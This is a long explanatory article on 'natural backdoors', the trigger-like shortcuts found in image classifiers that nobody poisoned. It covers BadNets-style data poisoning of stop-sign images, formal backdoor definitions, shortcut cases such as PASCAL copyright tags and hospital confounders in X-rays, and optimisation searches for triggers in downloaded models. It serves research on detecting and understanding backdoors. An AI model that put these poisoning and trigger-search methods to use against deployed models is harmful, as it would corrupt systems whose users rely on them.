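# Natural backdoors: trigger-like shortcuts in AI models that nobody poisoned

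## What a backdoor is, and how a clean model can have one

A backdoor, or trojan, is a weakness that makes a machine-learning model give one particular wrong output whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, is present in the input. The model otherwise behaves normally. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a word, or a transformation such as a colour filter, and it works on many different inputs. Researchers first described backdoors as a form of attack, in which somebody plants one by tampering with a model's training. Later studies found triggers of the same kind in models that nobody had tampered with, and many researchers call these natural backdoors.

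The difference matters most to somebody who has only the finished model. Organisations that buy a model from a vendor, download one from a public repository, or adapt one that somebody else trained see little or nothing of the original training data and procedure, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. Suppose an investigator with only the finished model finds a small square of coloured pixels that makes the model answer "speed limit" when pasted onto almost any photograph of a stop sign. An attacker may have planted that response, or it may be a by-product of ordinary training, in which case the people who built the model know no more about it than the investigator does.

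### Planting a backdoor with relabelled stop signs

The most common way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means tampering with the examples a model learns from. The stop-sign case comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They started with 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied the stop-sign photographs they wanted to poison, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the bottom of the sign in each copy, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. They then trained a standard object detector on the originals and the copies together.

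Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error over all the examples, including the doctored ones. The yellow square is the only thing that separates a doctored stop sign from a genuine one, so a network that fits both has to recognise stop signs as usual and change its answer when the square is there. The resulting model classified 90.3% of the stop signs that had the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on untouched photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the poisoned examples. When the trigger was a picture of a flower, the model misclassified 93.7% of the stop signs that had it, with no loss of average accuracy. Gu and his co-authors also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the model labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. A buyer who tests such a model on ordinary photographs will find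 nothing wrong, because none of them has the sticker.

A short formula describes the stamping of a patch onto an image:

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta$$

Here *x* is the original image and *x′* is the image with the trigger. The pattern *δ* holds the colours of the patch, and the mask *m* gives its position and strength. Both are the same size as the image, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern, and values in between blend the two. For example, with a mask value of 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern of brightness 255 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131. For the yellow square, the mask is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else.

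The target label is the output that a trigger pushes the model towards, here "speed limit". The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of inputs that the model assigns to the target label once the trigger is added. Some triggers work on inputs of every class and others only on one victim class, so interpreting an ASR requires knowing which inputs were counted. The 90.3% above was measured only on stop signs.

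A poisoned model has a backdoor that an attacker planted by tampering with its training data, training procedure or weights. A clean model is one whose training data and procedure nobody tampered with. It may still have triggers, because "clean" describes only the model's history.

### A definition that leaves out the attacker

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, set out to show that an attacker does not need poisoning. One of their examples is VGG16, a standard image classifier that anybody can download from the official site of the PyTorch software library. Without changing the model, they searched for a mask and a pattern that would make it assign a chosen label to images. The search produced a patch of roughly 22 × 22 pixels, on images of 224 × 224, that made the model assign that label to 93.82% of the 50,000 validation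 images of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. For comparison, they show a planted patch from a poisoned ImageNet model that covers about five times the area. Every clean model in their study had at least one trigger of some kind.

Tao and his co-authors define a backdoor by four properties, chosen to cover both planted and natural cases. Here, *f* is the model, *g* is the trigger (any fixed way of transforming an input; the patch formula is the simplest example), and *L* is the loss, a number that is small when the model's output agrees with a given label.

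The model must work, meaning that its average loss on ordinary, correctly labeled inputs, E[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)], stays below a small threshold. Without this requirement, any bad classifier would qualify. Reese and colleagues report that, in practice, a network that keeps misclassifying some category can be hard to tell from one with a trojan, and that their evaluators had to build accurate models to keep the two apart.

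The model must also be exploitable, meaning that inputs with the trigger go to the intended target label, and the trigger must be uniform, meaning that the same transformation does this for most inputs of the victim class. A single condition covers both:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \text{ in the victim class}}\left[L(f(g(x)),\, y_t)\right] \le \tau$$

where *y*ₜ is the target label and *τ* a small number. The condition is stricter than it may look. With the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target label), every input that fails to flip contributes at least ln 2, about 0.69, because its target label has a probability of one half at most. An average loss of 0.07 therefore leaves room for about 10% of failures, and the ASR has to be 90% or so. But the definition fixes no value for *τ*. Whether a pattern that flips 70% of inputs counts as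 a backdoor is up to whoever applies it.

The remaining property is stability of human perception. A person who looks at the altered input must still put it in its original class. The trigger can be visible, like a yellow square on a stop sign, as long as people still see a stop sign. Without a requirement like this, triggers are trivially easy to find. In *EX-RAY*, a method for telling planted triggers from natural ones, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) observe that if 80% of any picture is covered with a picture of another class, the model will very likely report the other class. They are willing to count the covered area as a natural trigger. Under the four-property definition it is not a trigger, because a person would change their answer too.

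Nobody can write down a function that classifies images exactly as people do, so Tao and his co-authors instead limit how far the trigger may change the input. They limit the number of altered pixels for a patch, and the change in summary statistics of the image's style for a colour filter. This makes the definition usable, but it adds another threshold that somebody has to choose, and more models will count as having backdoors if that threshold is generous.

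None of the four properties refers to how the trigger came to work, and Tao and colleagues say this is deliberate. Their definition covers both planted backdoors, which require someone to maliciously interfere with the data or training, and natural ones, which exist in models with trusted data and a trusted training procedure. An investigator can therefore establish that a model has a backdoor in this sense without knowing whether anyone attacked it.

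### Adversarial examples and universal perturbations

Natural backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, another well-known weakness of clean models. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that an already trained model misclassifies it. In the classic form, the attacker computes a separate change for each image, too faint for people to notice. A trigger may be conspicuous, and the same trigger has to work on most inputs. Because triggers may alter an input heavily, training a model to withstand faint perturbations does little to remove its backdoors, according to earlier work that Tao and his co-authors cite.

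Attacks on stop signs can fall between a planted backdoor and a natural one. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), the attackers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and fooled a road-sign classifier that nobody had poisoned. The stickers worked in 100% of the photographs taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. According to a review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the classifier mistook the sign for "Speed Limit 45", but such signs did not then seem dangerous to the object detectors more common in autonomous vehicles. From the roadside, the result looks just like that of the yellow square, but the attacker had to do something different. Gu and colleagues explain that the sticker attack assumes a network nobody has tampered with and has to compute a pattern that happens to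 fool it, whereas a poisoner picks any pattern and trains the network to respond to it. Because the stickers worked across distances and angles, they have some of the uniformity of a trigger, though only for one kind of sign.

Taken literally, the four-property definition includes even ordinary adversarial examples. It allows the trigger to be any fixed transformation, and a fixed procedure that computes a new faint perturbation for every image formally qualifies. Tao and his co-authors do accept triggers whose pattern and position vary from image to image, provided that one function generates them all. Their searches exclude ordinary adversarial examples because they allow only simple families of functions, such as a mask with a pattern or a single layer of image processing. Uniformity is therefore best understood as requiring a simple transformation that also works on new inputs.

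The universal adversarial perturbation is closer still to a natural backdoor. It is a single change, also found by search after training, that causes errors on most images. Tao and his co-authors distinguish it from natural backdoors by its scope, because in its original form it has to be imperceptible, alters pixels only within a tight bound, and aims at no particular label. These restrictions apply only to that version of the technique. If the search instead looks for a visible patch with a target label, the result satisfies their definition of a backdoor.

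*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that process program code, draws the line elsewhere. It requires a natural trigger to originate in the untampered training data. For instance, a variable name may have happened to accompany one label, and the model learned it as a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being what the task is about). A universal perturbation need not have such an origin. This distinction is more interesting but harder to apply, since the paper also finds its triggers by optimisation, treating the recovered strings as probes that expose what the model has already learned. Showing that a given string is a natural trigger requires tracing it to the training data, which an investigator with only the finished model cannot do.

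### Backdoor, trojan or vulnerability

Researchers disagree about what to call these backdoors, and the disagreement is partly about blame. Tao and colleagues chose "natural backdoor" by analogy with software. A programmer can plant a security hole on purpose, but many holes come from honest mistakes, and an intruder can use either kind. Chen and colleagues keep the term for the same reason. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the earlier study, uses the same analogy but the term "inherent backdoor".

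The TrojAI evaluators prefer the term "natural vulnerability" because, they argue, "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate the model, and a brittle or misleading feature is not evidence of such intent. Yet the executive summary of the TrojAI report discusses "Natural Trojans", which contradicts its own definition of AI trojans as malicious and intentional. Their concept is also wider than Tao's. It covers any feature of the input that someone can alter in a specific way to change the model's answer without changing the true class, and in their analysis any wrong answer counts. They give the example of a model that sorts aerial photographs and associates playing fields with schools. It labels a military base with a football pitch as a "school", and an adversary who learned of this could build a pitch to cause the error.

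The software analogy supports the evaluators, because programmers usually keep the word "backdoor" for a deliberate way in and call an accidental flaw a bug or a vulnerability. Gu and colleagues made the same distinction in 2017, when they described adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models" and contrasted them with the backdoor that their own attack introduced. The argument for the term "natural backdoor" is that anyone who relies on the model faces a similar danger whether the pattern was planted or arose by accident, because whoever finds it can use it.

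Liu and colleagues, who used the term "natural backdoor" before Tao's study appeared, say that model creators should not be blamed for natural backdoors. They advise users to discard a model with a planted backdoor as malicious, but to keep using one with natural backdoors, with discretion and some tolerance for error. If a detector reports a clean model as poisoned, a false positive, users who follow this advice will discard a model they could have kept, and suspicion will fall on a creator who planted nothing.

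The term "natural backdoor" has other meanings. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) applies it to everyday objects that already appear together in public image collections. An attacker could take the photographs of tables with a pencil on them and relabel them as chairs, making the pencil a trigger without editing any pixels. The trigger in this case is natural, but the attacker still plants the backdoor. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for the underlying conditions that lead a model to misjudge its input, such as those behind accidents on particular stretches of road. That would cover many ordinary errors. In the narrower sense that comes from Tao's definition, a natural backdoor requires both a trigger with all four properties and a model produced by a standard procedure on untampered data. "Inherent backdoor" means the same thing,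 as do "natural trojan" and "natural vulnerability" in most papers.

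## How ordinary training data produces trigger-like features

The yellow square in the stop-sign attack became a trigger because training rewards the use of any pattern that helps predict the labels, regardless of how it got there. An ordinary collection of photographs can also contain a pattern that mostly appears with one label, and a model trained on it may respond to that shortcut much as the poisoned model responds to the square. Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse was reading its questioners' faces.

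### The copyright tag on the horse pictures

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 labelled photographs that served as a standard test for image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left. The photographs came from an automatic search of Flickr, where horse pictures very often had these tags. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the competition's organisers nor its participants noticed the tags for many years.

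Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on these photographs. One was an older design that describes an image by statistics of small local patterns, called Fisher vectors, and adds them up with fixed weights. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet. To find out what each model relied on, they divided its score for a picture into contributions from individual pixels and mapped the pixels that contributed most. When the Fisher-vector model recognised a horse in a tagged picture, the largest contributions came from the corner with the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse picture that this model had classified correctly, it no longer detected a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow, the model detected a horse in that picture.

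An invented example shows how training can lead to this. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training pictures show horses, that 20 of those have the tag, and that only one of the other 900 pictures has it. The tag is then 0.2 ÷ (1/900) = 180 times as common on horse pictures as on the rest. A model that treats the tag as a separate piece of evidence, and weighs it correctly, multiplies the odds of "horse" by 180 whenever the tag is there. If the wheels and windows in a picture of a car put the odds of "horse" at 1 to 50, the tag raises them to 180 ÷ 50, or 3.6 to 1 in favour, and the model answers "horse". This way of weighing the evidence is still almost always right on the training pictures, because hardly any of them show a car with the tag.

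Ordinary testing does not expose the problem, because the test photographs come from the same source and have the same tags. On horses, the Fisher-vector model scored 80.45% and the neural network 81.60% in average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the right pictures above the others. Lapuschkin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two, even though removing the tag barely changed the network's answer.

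Models trained on the same photographs do not always learn the same shortcut. Lapuschkin and his co-authors think the network ignored the tag because it had already learned what horses look like from its earlier training on ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and sorrel horses. They also attribute the older model's reliance on the tag to its design, which divides the image into areas and represents each with its own set of numbers. A linear classifier can then put a large weight on the corner where the tag usually is.

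But the network had its own shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled the margins of each photograph by repeating its border pixels. On pictures of aeroplanes the margins were mostly plain blue, and the network partly relied on them to recognise the class. Filling the margins differently strongly affected its output. Nobody had noticed this when looking through the relevance maps for all 20 classes, and the researchers found it only after a program grouped similar maps together. The pattern came partly from the software that prepared the pictures for training, so even someone looking carefully at the original photographs would have missed it.

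Deep networks can also learn to respond to the watermark itself. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), researchers trained a deep network to treat the PASCAL horses as anomalies and ImageNet pictures as normal. The network responded more strongly to the watermark, and to bars, grids and fences, than to the horses. The researchers explain that these features separated the training pictures well, and nothing in the training indicated that they would be unwelcome later.

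The tag comes close to a natural backdoor under the four-property definition. The model works well on ordinary pictures, people still see a car when the tag is added, and the same mark can be pasted anywhere. But Lapuschkin and colleagues showed the change from "car" to "horse" only on individual pictures. To show that the trigger is uniform, somebody would have to paste the tag onto many pictures of other things and report the attack success rate.

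### Hospitals that stood in for a diagnosis

A shortcut can be less compact than the tag. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The share of X-rays positive for pneumonia was 34.2% at the Mount Sinai hospitals and 1.2% at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Another network, given only the image, correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of these two.

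The hospital where an X-ray was taken is a strong predictor of its label. Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without considering the patient's lungs, gave 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals achieved 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

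The drop could also have come from other differences in Indiana's patients or equipment, so Zech and his co-authors ran a controlled experiment to test whether the network relied on the hospital. Each training group had 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients, with pneumonia in 5% of the total. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the original hospitals. When one had about ten times the rate of the other, the model did better on new X-rays from those hospitals, but not on those from Indiana.

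This is strong evidence that co-occurrence causes a model to use a shortcut. The X-rays were real, and when the experimenters changed how strongly the hospital correlated with the diagnosis, the model's behaviour changed too. But the result doesn't show that the shortcut works as a trigger, because the experimenters did not add one hospital's marks to another's X-rays to see whether the diagnosis flipped. Zech and colleagues give laterality labels, which distinguish a patient's left side from the right, as an example of an influential clue to the hospital. But many other regions of the image also indicated the hospital, so pasting in a marker might not be enough to change the diagnosis. An attacker might have to alter the look of the whole image, as a colour filter does.

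### Triggers that carry over to other models

People can see a copyright tag in the corner of a picture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that models also use features that predict the label but that people do not see. If so, a search could find a working trigger even in a model whose training pictures contain no visible tag, and that trigger could look meaningless while exploiting a real pattern in the data.

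If natural triggers exploit features of the training data, a trigger made for some models should also work on others trained on the same data. Tao and colleagues tested this with eight classifiers of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Using 100 images, they searched for triggers that fooled three models with different architectures (arrangements of layers) at once, then tried those triggers on the other five models.

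Two of the four triggers were patches, and two transformed an image's overall features, much like a colour filter. One trigger of each kind was meant to make models assign the target label to every image, and the other to images from a single victim class. On models that had not been used in the search, most of the triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) above 70%. The feature transformation meant for all classes was weaker, but it still flipped around half of the test images to the target label on three of the models. Tao and colleagues compare these figures with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

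The triggers are therefore not accidents of one network's weights. But the 10% baseline is easy to beat, because any patch that covers part of a small picture will cause some errors. A random patch of the same size would have been a stricter comparison. The triggers with a single victim class involved classes 5 and 3, which are dogs and cats in the usual CIFAR-10 numbering, and classifiers often confuse those two without any trigger.

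A more serious limitation is that all eight models learned from the same dataset, so the experiment varied the architecture but not the supposed cause. It shows that the triggers do not depend on one particular architecture, but the models share more than their training data. All are convolutional networks, which process images by passing small filters over them. A patch might also work because its texture resembles a cat's fur. It might then fool a model trained on any photographs of cats, and the cause would be the category rather than this dataset. Separating these explanations would require changing the data, as Zech and colleagues did with the hospitals, and seeing whether the triggers stop working.

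Tao and his co-authors examined architecture and training procedure more closely. They made triggers from two models of the same architectural family and tested them on other models. Most worked better within the family than outside it, although a patch for a single victim class worked almost everywhere. This may explain the high ASRs in the main experiment, where triggers had to work on three different architectures at once. That requirement rules out triggers that work on only one architecture and leaves those most likely to transfer.

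Tao and colleagues also retrained one network from scratch several times, changing one setting at a time. Using smaller batches, the groups of images processed between weight updates, reduced the attack success rate of the old triggers by around 20%. Changing the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, noticeably affected one of the patches. In most cases the triggers still worked, usually on at least about half the images. They conclude that the dataset is the main cause and that architecture and training procedure matter less. Their results fit that conclusion, but they fit equally well if the data offer many usable features and the architecture and settings determine which ones a given model learns.

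They suggest that more diverse data might reduce the problem. But size and variety alone are unlikely to be enough, since the VGG16 model with a 93.82% trigger was trained on ImageNet, which is far larger and more varied than CIFAR-10.

### Jeans, fences and relabelled photographs

Co-occurring objects are easy to find in public image collections, but they do not always produce a shortcut. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, the 2022 conference version of work by Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues on everyday objects as triggers, presents a way to search for them in ImageNet and Open Images, a large collection that labels all the objects in each photograph. The team wanted to save researchers from having to photograph objects together themselves, which had taken months for an earlier set of about 3,000 pictures.

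Their method turns a collection of photographs into a graph. Each point is a kind of object, and a line joins two objects that appear in the same photographs. The line's weight is the number of those photographs, so if 100 pictures show both jeans and a guitar, the line between them has a weight of 100. A good trigger object should appear with many other objects, and often with each, so the method ranks the points by several standard measures of how central they are to the graph.

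The next step is to choose which classes to poison. If jeans are the trigger, but guitars and motorcycles also appear together in many photographs, a model might associate the target label with guitars instead of jeans. The method therefore uses a large set of classes that often appear with the trigger but rarely with one another. Wenger and colleagues kept only sets of at least five classes, with at least 200 photographs per class without the trigger and 50 with it. They also rejected triggers such as hands and eyes, which could set off the backdoor by accident. In Open Images, jeans were a suitable trigger for classes that include guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and horses. In ImageNet, a chain-link fence could serve as the trigger for tigers, cougars and Arctic foxes, presumably because people photograph these animals in enclosures.

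None of this creates a backdoor until somebody changes the labels. Wenger and colleagues trained models on subsets of Open Images. With the correct labels, the models assigned 0% of the photographs containing the trigger object to the target label. When the researchers poisoned a fifth of the training photographs by relabelling them, that figure rose to 68%, and accuracy on photographs without the trigger fell from 79% to 72%. When they also skipped the step that separates overlapping classes, the models assigned 63% of the trigger photographs to the target label, and accuracy on the others was 58%.

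The 0% result makes sense because jeans appear with guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and many other objects, so relying on them would not help a model choose among these labels. The copyright tag, by contrast, appeared almost only with horses. The graph method tends to select objects that appear with many others, which makes them poor candidates for natural shortcuts. Relabelling the photographs then creates the strong association with a single label that the PASCAL collection had by accident. Finding natural shortcuts with the same graph would mean searching for objects that appear with only one class, which is close to a use that Wenger and colleagues propose for future work.

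### Scoring hidden attributes in satellite images

Like labeled objects, the time, place and weather of a photograph can correlate with a class, and a model may work less well under some of these conditions. The TrojAI evaluators, whose military base example appeared above, developed a score for finding such weaknesses in a clean model. It measures how much an attribute's value affects the model's error rate when the true class stays the same.

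In their notation, *Y* is the true class, *Z* is an attribute such as cloud cover, and *M* is 1 when the model makes an error and 0 when it does not. The average causal effect of changing the attribute from *z′* to *z*, for images of class *y*, is

$$\mathrm{ACE} = \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(Z=z),\, Y=y] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(Z=z'),\, Y=y]$$

The expression *do*(*Z* = *z*) means setting the attribute to *z* and leaving everything else unchanged. Here, that would require photographing the same bases under clear skies and again under cloud. The evaluators had only existing photographs, so they assumed that the attributes are independent of the class and of one another. Under that assumption, setting an attribute gives the same error rate as observing it, and the effect is the error rate in one group of photographs minus the error rate in the other.

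Small groups can differ by chance, so the score divides this difference by its expected random variation:

$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

Here *p* and *p′* are the error rates in the two groups, *n* and *n′* are the numbers of photographs, and *p*\* is the error rate for the two groups combined. This is the standard z-score for comparing two proportions. If there is no real difference, it lies between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. A model's overall score is the highest value over all classes, attributes and changes.

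Suppose a model misclassifies 80 of 200 cloudy photographs of hospitals and 250 of 1,000 clear ones. The error rates are 40% and 25%, and the rate for all 1,200 photographs is 27.5%. The score is the difference in error rates, 0.15, divided by √(0.275 × 0.725 × (1/200 + 1/1,000)), or about 0.0346, which gives about 4.3. With ten times as many photographs and the same error rates, the score would be 13.7. A very high score can therefore result from either a large number of photographs or a large effect.

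The evaluators applied the method to a vision transformer, a type of neural network, that they had adapted to a public set of over a million satellite images. The model had to recognise about 60 kinds of place, such as airports and hospitals, and was right 67% of the time. The evaluators examined the month, hour of the day, cloud cover and UTM zone (one of 60 strips that divide the globe by longitude). For military facilities, photographs taken between 8:00 and 9:00 scored −14.3 compared with the rest of the day, and photographs from UTM zones 36 to 40 scored −15.5. The evaluators interpret the second score as a lower error rate inside those zones. By the same reading, the model did better on military facilities photographed between 8:00 and 9:00 than at other hours.

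For each attribute, the evaluators tried many ways of dividing the photographs and reported the one with the most extreme score. For the hour of the day, they tried 288 windows, starting at each of the 24 hours and lasting from one to 12 hours. If they tried every width of window they allowed, they made more than 100,000 comparisons over all the attributes and classes. One or two of those should reach 4.3 or −4.3 by chance, so a score like the one in the invented example would mean little. Chance could not plausibly produce a score of −14.3, even across that many comparisons, if the photographs are independent of one another. If many of them show the same few bases, the effective number of photographs is smaller and the score is more extreme than it should be.

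The assumption that the attributes are independent is harder to defend, and the evaluators themselves call it strong, though common in machine learning. UTM zones 36 to 40 run from 30 to 60 degrees east. If the hours are in universal time, 8:00 in those zones is between 10:00 and noon by the sun, and many imaging satellites pass over each place at about that solar time. Photographs taken between 8:00 and 9:00 would then come largely from the same part of the world, and the two scores could reflect a single effect. The actual cause might also be something other than the hour or the longitude, such as the way military bases in that region are built. Photographs of the same base at different hours would resolve the question, which comparing different bases cannot do.

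Even if the hour did affect the error rate, it would be very different from a trigger. The score includes errors of every kind, while a trigger pushes inputs towards one target label. If the error rate rose from 25% to 40%, most images would still be classified correctly. An adversary also has little control over when a satellite passes, although they can build a football pitch.

The evaluators describe the analysis as exploratory. They developed the score to find out whether models with strong natural weaknesses also cause more false positives. They had reason to suspect this because, in some rounds of the programme, the clean models that detectors misjudged came disproportionately from particular datasets. They left that comparison to future work, and proposed training models on data in which the association between football pitches and schools is deliberately made stronger or weaker. Unlike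 the CIFAR-10 transfer test, this experiment would change the data itself, as the X-ray study did.

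## Trigger patterns found in clean image classifiers

The TrojAI score shows under which conditions a clean model makes more errors, but it does not produce a usable trigger. Tao and colleagues searched for triggers directly in 56 models downloaded from the internet, and the VGG16 patch and the CIFAR-10 transfer test both come from that survey. Forty of the models classify images. The team drew 20 at random from the ImageNet models on PyTorch's official site and 20 from CIFAR-10 models in two popular public repositories. Another 14 models classify text, and two analyse program code. The assumption that nobody had tampered with the models rests on the reputation of their sources, since a downloaded model does not reveal how it was trained.

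### Known attacks as templates

Searching for a trigger requires some idea of what it might look like. Tao and his co-authors used 20 published backdoor attacks as templates, 11 of them for images, and looked for triggers of the same form in clean models. One attack, for example, blends a faint cartoon into the poisoned photographs. For that attack, they looked for a pattern that makes a clean model give the target label when blended in no more strongly than the cartoon.

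They describe the image triggers with two adjustable functions. For local changes they use the patch formula, with a mask and pattern that may vary from image to image. For most changes to the whole image, an encoder converts the image into numbers that describe features such as colour and texture, a convolutional layer modifies those numbers, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. The search leaves the model alone and adjusts only the trigger's parameters, written *θ*, to minimise

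$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(g_\theta(x)),\, y_t) + \lambda k \left(\frac{\Phi(h(g_\theta(x)),\, h(x))}{\beta}\right)^{b}\right]$$

The first term is the classification loss for the target label, and the second is a penalty on the size of the change. The function *h* converts an image into the form that the search compares, which may be its pixels, and Φ is the distance between the original and altered versions. The number *β* is the size limit, *λ* and *k* set the weight of the penalty, and *b*, which is greater than 1, makes the penalty rise steeply. If *b* were 10, the penalty would be about a thousand times smaller at half the limit than at the limit, and about a thousand times larger at twice the limit. Without the penalty, the search could replace the whole image with a picture of the target class.

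Tao and colleagues sort image backdoors into four classes according to what the search keeps small:

- Class I limits the number of altered pixels, but each of them may change completely.
- Class II limits the total difference over all pixels (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so nearly every pixel can change a little.
- Class III limits the largest change at any one pixel.
- Class IV limits the change in the image's features, which allows a new colour style that alters most pixels a great deal.

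A natural trigger counted as valid only if it was no larger than the planted trigger used as its template, by the size measure for its class.

The team first tried the searches on poisoned models. Most of the recovered triggers resembled the planted ones, but some looked quite different and still had very high attack success rates, up to 100%. The searches can therefore find a planted backdoor, but they don't always recover the attacker's pattern.

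### What the searches found

For most searches, the team used 100 images on a CIFAR-10 model and 300 on an ImageNet model. They measured the ASR on the whole test set, so a high figure means the trigger also works on images the search never used. They tried five or six random target labels for triggers meant to work on every class, and three to five random pairs of victim and target class for the others. The table gives averages over the 20 CIFAR-10 models for eight of the 11 kinds of trigger. The column for all classes averages each model's highest ASR among the target labels tried.

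| Trigger | Class | ASR, all classes | ASR, one victim class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch: fixed pattern in a fixed place | I | 88.31% | 94.52% |
| Dynamic: patch whose pattern and place vary | I | 83.58% | 89.22% |
| Input-aware: pattern and shape computed for each image | I | 57.73% | 46.99% |
| Composite: half of the image replaced | I | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| WaNet: slight elastic warping | II | 31.50% | 44.50% |
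| Invisible: faint, noise-like change everywhere | II | 95.53% | 91.22% |
| Blend: second picture or pattern mixed in | III | 86.39% | 94.67% |
| DFST: sunrise-like colour style | IV | 89.78% | 96.64% |

Each of the 20 models had a patch that made it give the same wrong label to more than 75% of the test images. With a threshold of 90%, only 11 would count as having a patch backdoor that works on all classes, so the survey's finding that natural backdoors are everywhere depends partly on the threshold.

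The ImageNet results are similar. The VGG16 patch has an attack success rate of 93.82% and covers 0.9% of the image, compared with 4.6% for the planted patch. The team also found colour filters that changed the predictions for up to 98% of the images from a victim class, both in the same VGG16 model and in another clean model, ShuffleNetV2. A dynamic trigger made a third clean model, DenseNet-161, classify every cat image as a bird.

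Tao and colleagues concluded in 2022 that clean models are often more vulnerable than poisoned ones, because natural triggers are small and people are less likely to notice a small patch. The comparison is unfair because the search for natural triggers favored small patches, whereas the poisoner chose the size of the planted one. The same search on the poisoned model might also find a patch smaller than the planted one.

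The team also looked for a kind of trigger that none of their 20 templates used. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine ripples. A fixed change to these waves, mainly to the fine ripples, had an average ASR of 89.40% across the 20 CIFAR-10 models. The change looks like raindrops or water waves in the altered pictures. Natural triggers can evidently take forms that attackers have not yet thought of, so a survey based on known attacks will miss some.

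### Why warping rarely works

WaNet, the attack with the lowest figures in the table, bends an image slightly, so that straight lines become a little wavy. Tao and colleagues explain that the trigger depends on a very specific twist of fine lines, which does not happen in the real world. A poisoner can teach a model to associate the twist with a target label by supplying warped pictures that all have that label. A model trained on ordinary photographs has no examples from which to learn this association. This fits the view that natural triggers exploit features of the training data.

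Their conclusion that natural backdoors of the WaNet type do not exist is too strong. With a single victim class, the average ASR for warping was close to the average for input-aware triggers, and on one model it reached 60.76%. The search may also be poorly suited to warping. It imitates the warp with a convolutional layer, which applies the same filter at every position, but an elastic warp moves different parts of the picture in different directions. The search did recover planted WaNet triggers, so it can find at least some warps.

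Other methods adjust pixel movements directly. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes how to fool classifiers by computing a separate warp for each image. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) instead searches for one set of pixel movements to apply to every image, which is closer to a trigger. Running such a universal search on the 20 CIFAR-10 models would help show whether natural warping triggers are rare or the survey's method missed them.

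### Counting natural backdoors

The survey reports 315 natural backdoors. Tao and his co-authors also ran three existing scanners for planted backdoors on the downloaded models. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small mask and pattern that flip many inputs to one label, found 24. ABS, which first looks for suspicious neurons by artificially raising their activity, found 53. DualTanh, which approximates the number of altered pixels with a smooth function, found 65.

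The three scanners found only patch triggers, so the gap between 65 and 315 partly reflects how many kinds of trigger the survey covered. Finding more natural triggers helps map a model's weaknesses, but the same triggers may cause false positives in a scanner meant to detect poisoning.

In *Isolate Trigger*, another team reconstructed triggers for clean classifiers trained on different data: handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. Each trigger pushed inputs towards one particular class, with ASRs of 81.42%, 73.66% and 90.48% respectively. These figures are in the same range as many of the survey's.

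### Changes in the 2024 version

The peer-reviewed 2024 version of the survey leaves out the two models for program code, which Chen and colleagues studied later, but reports the same CIFAR-10 results and the same total of 315. In 2022, Tao and colleagues had reported at least one natural backdoor in each of the 56 models, so removing two models should have lowered the total unless it never included them. The total is therefore best treated as a rough figure. The 2024 version also drops the claim that clean models are often more vulnerable than poisoned ones. It weakens the 2022 claim that retraining a model against natural triggers can remove them, saying only that this might work to some extent.

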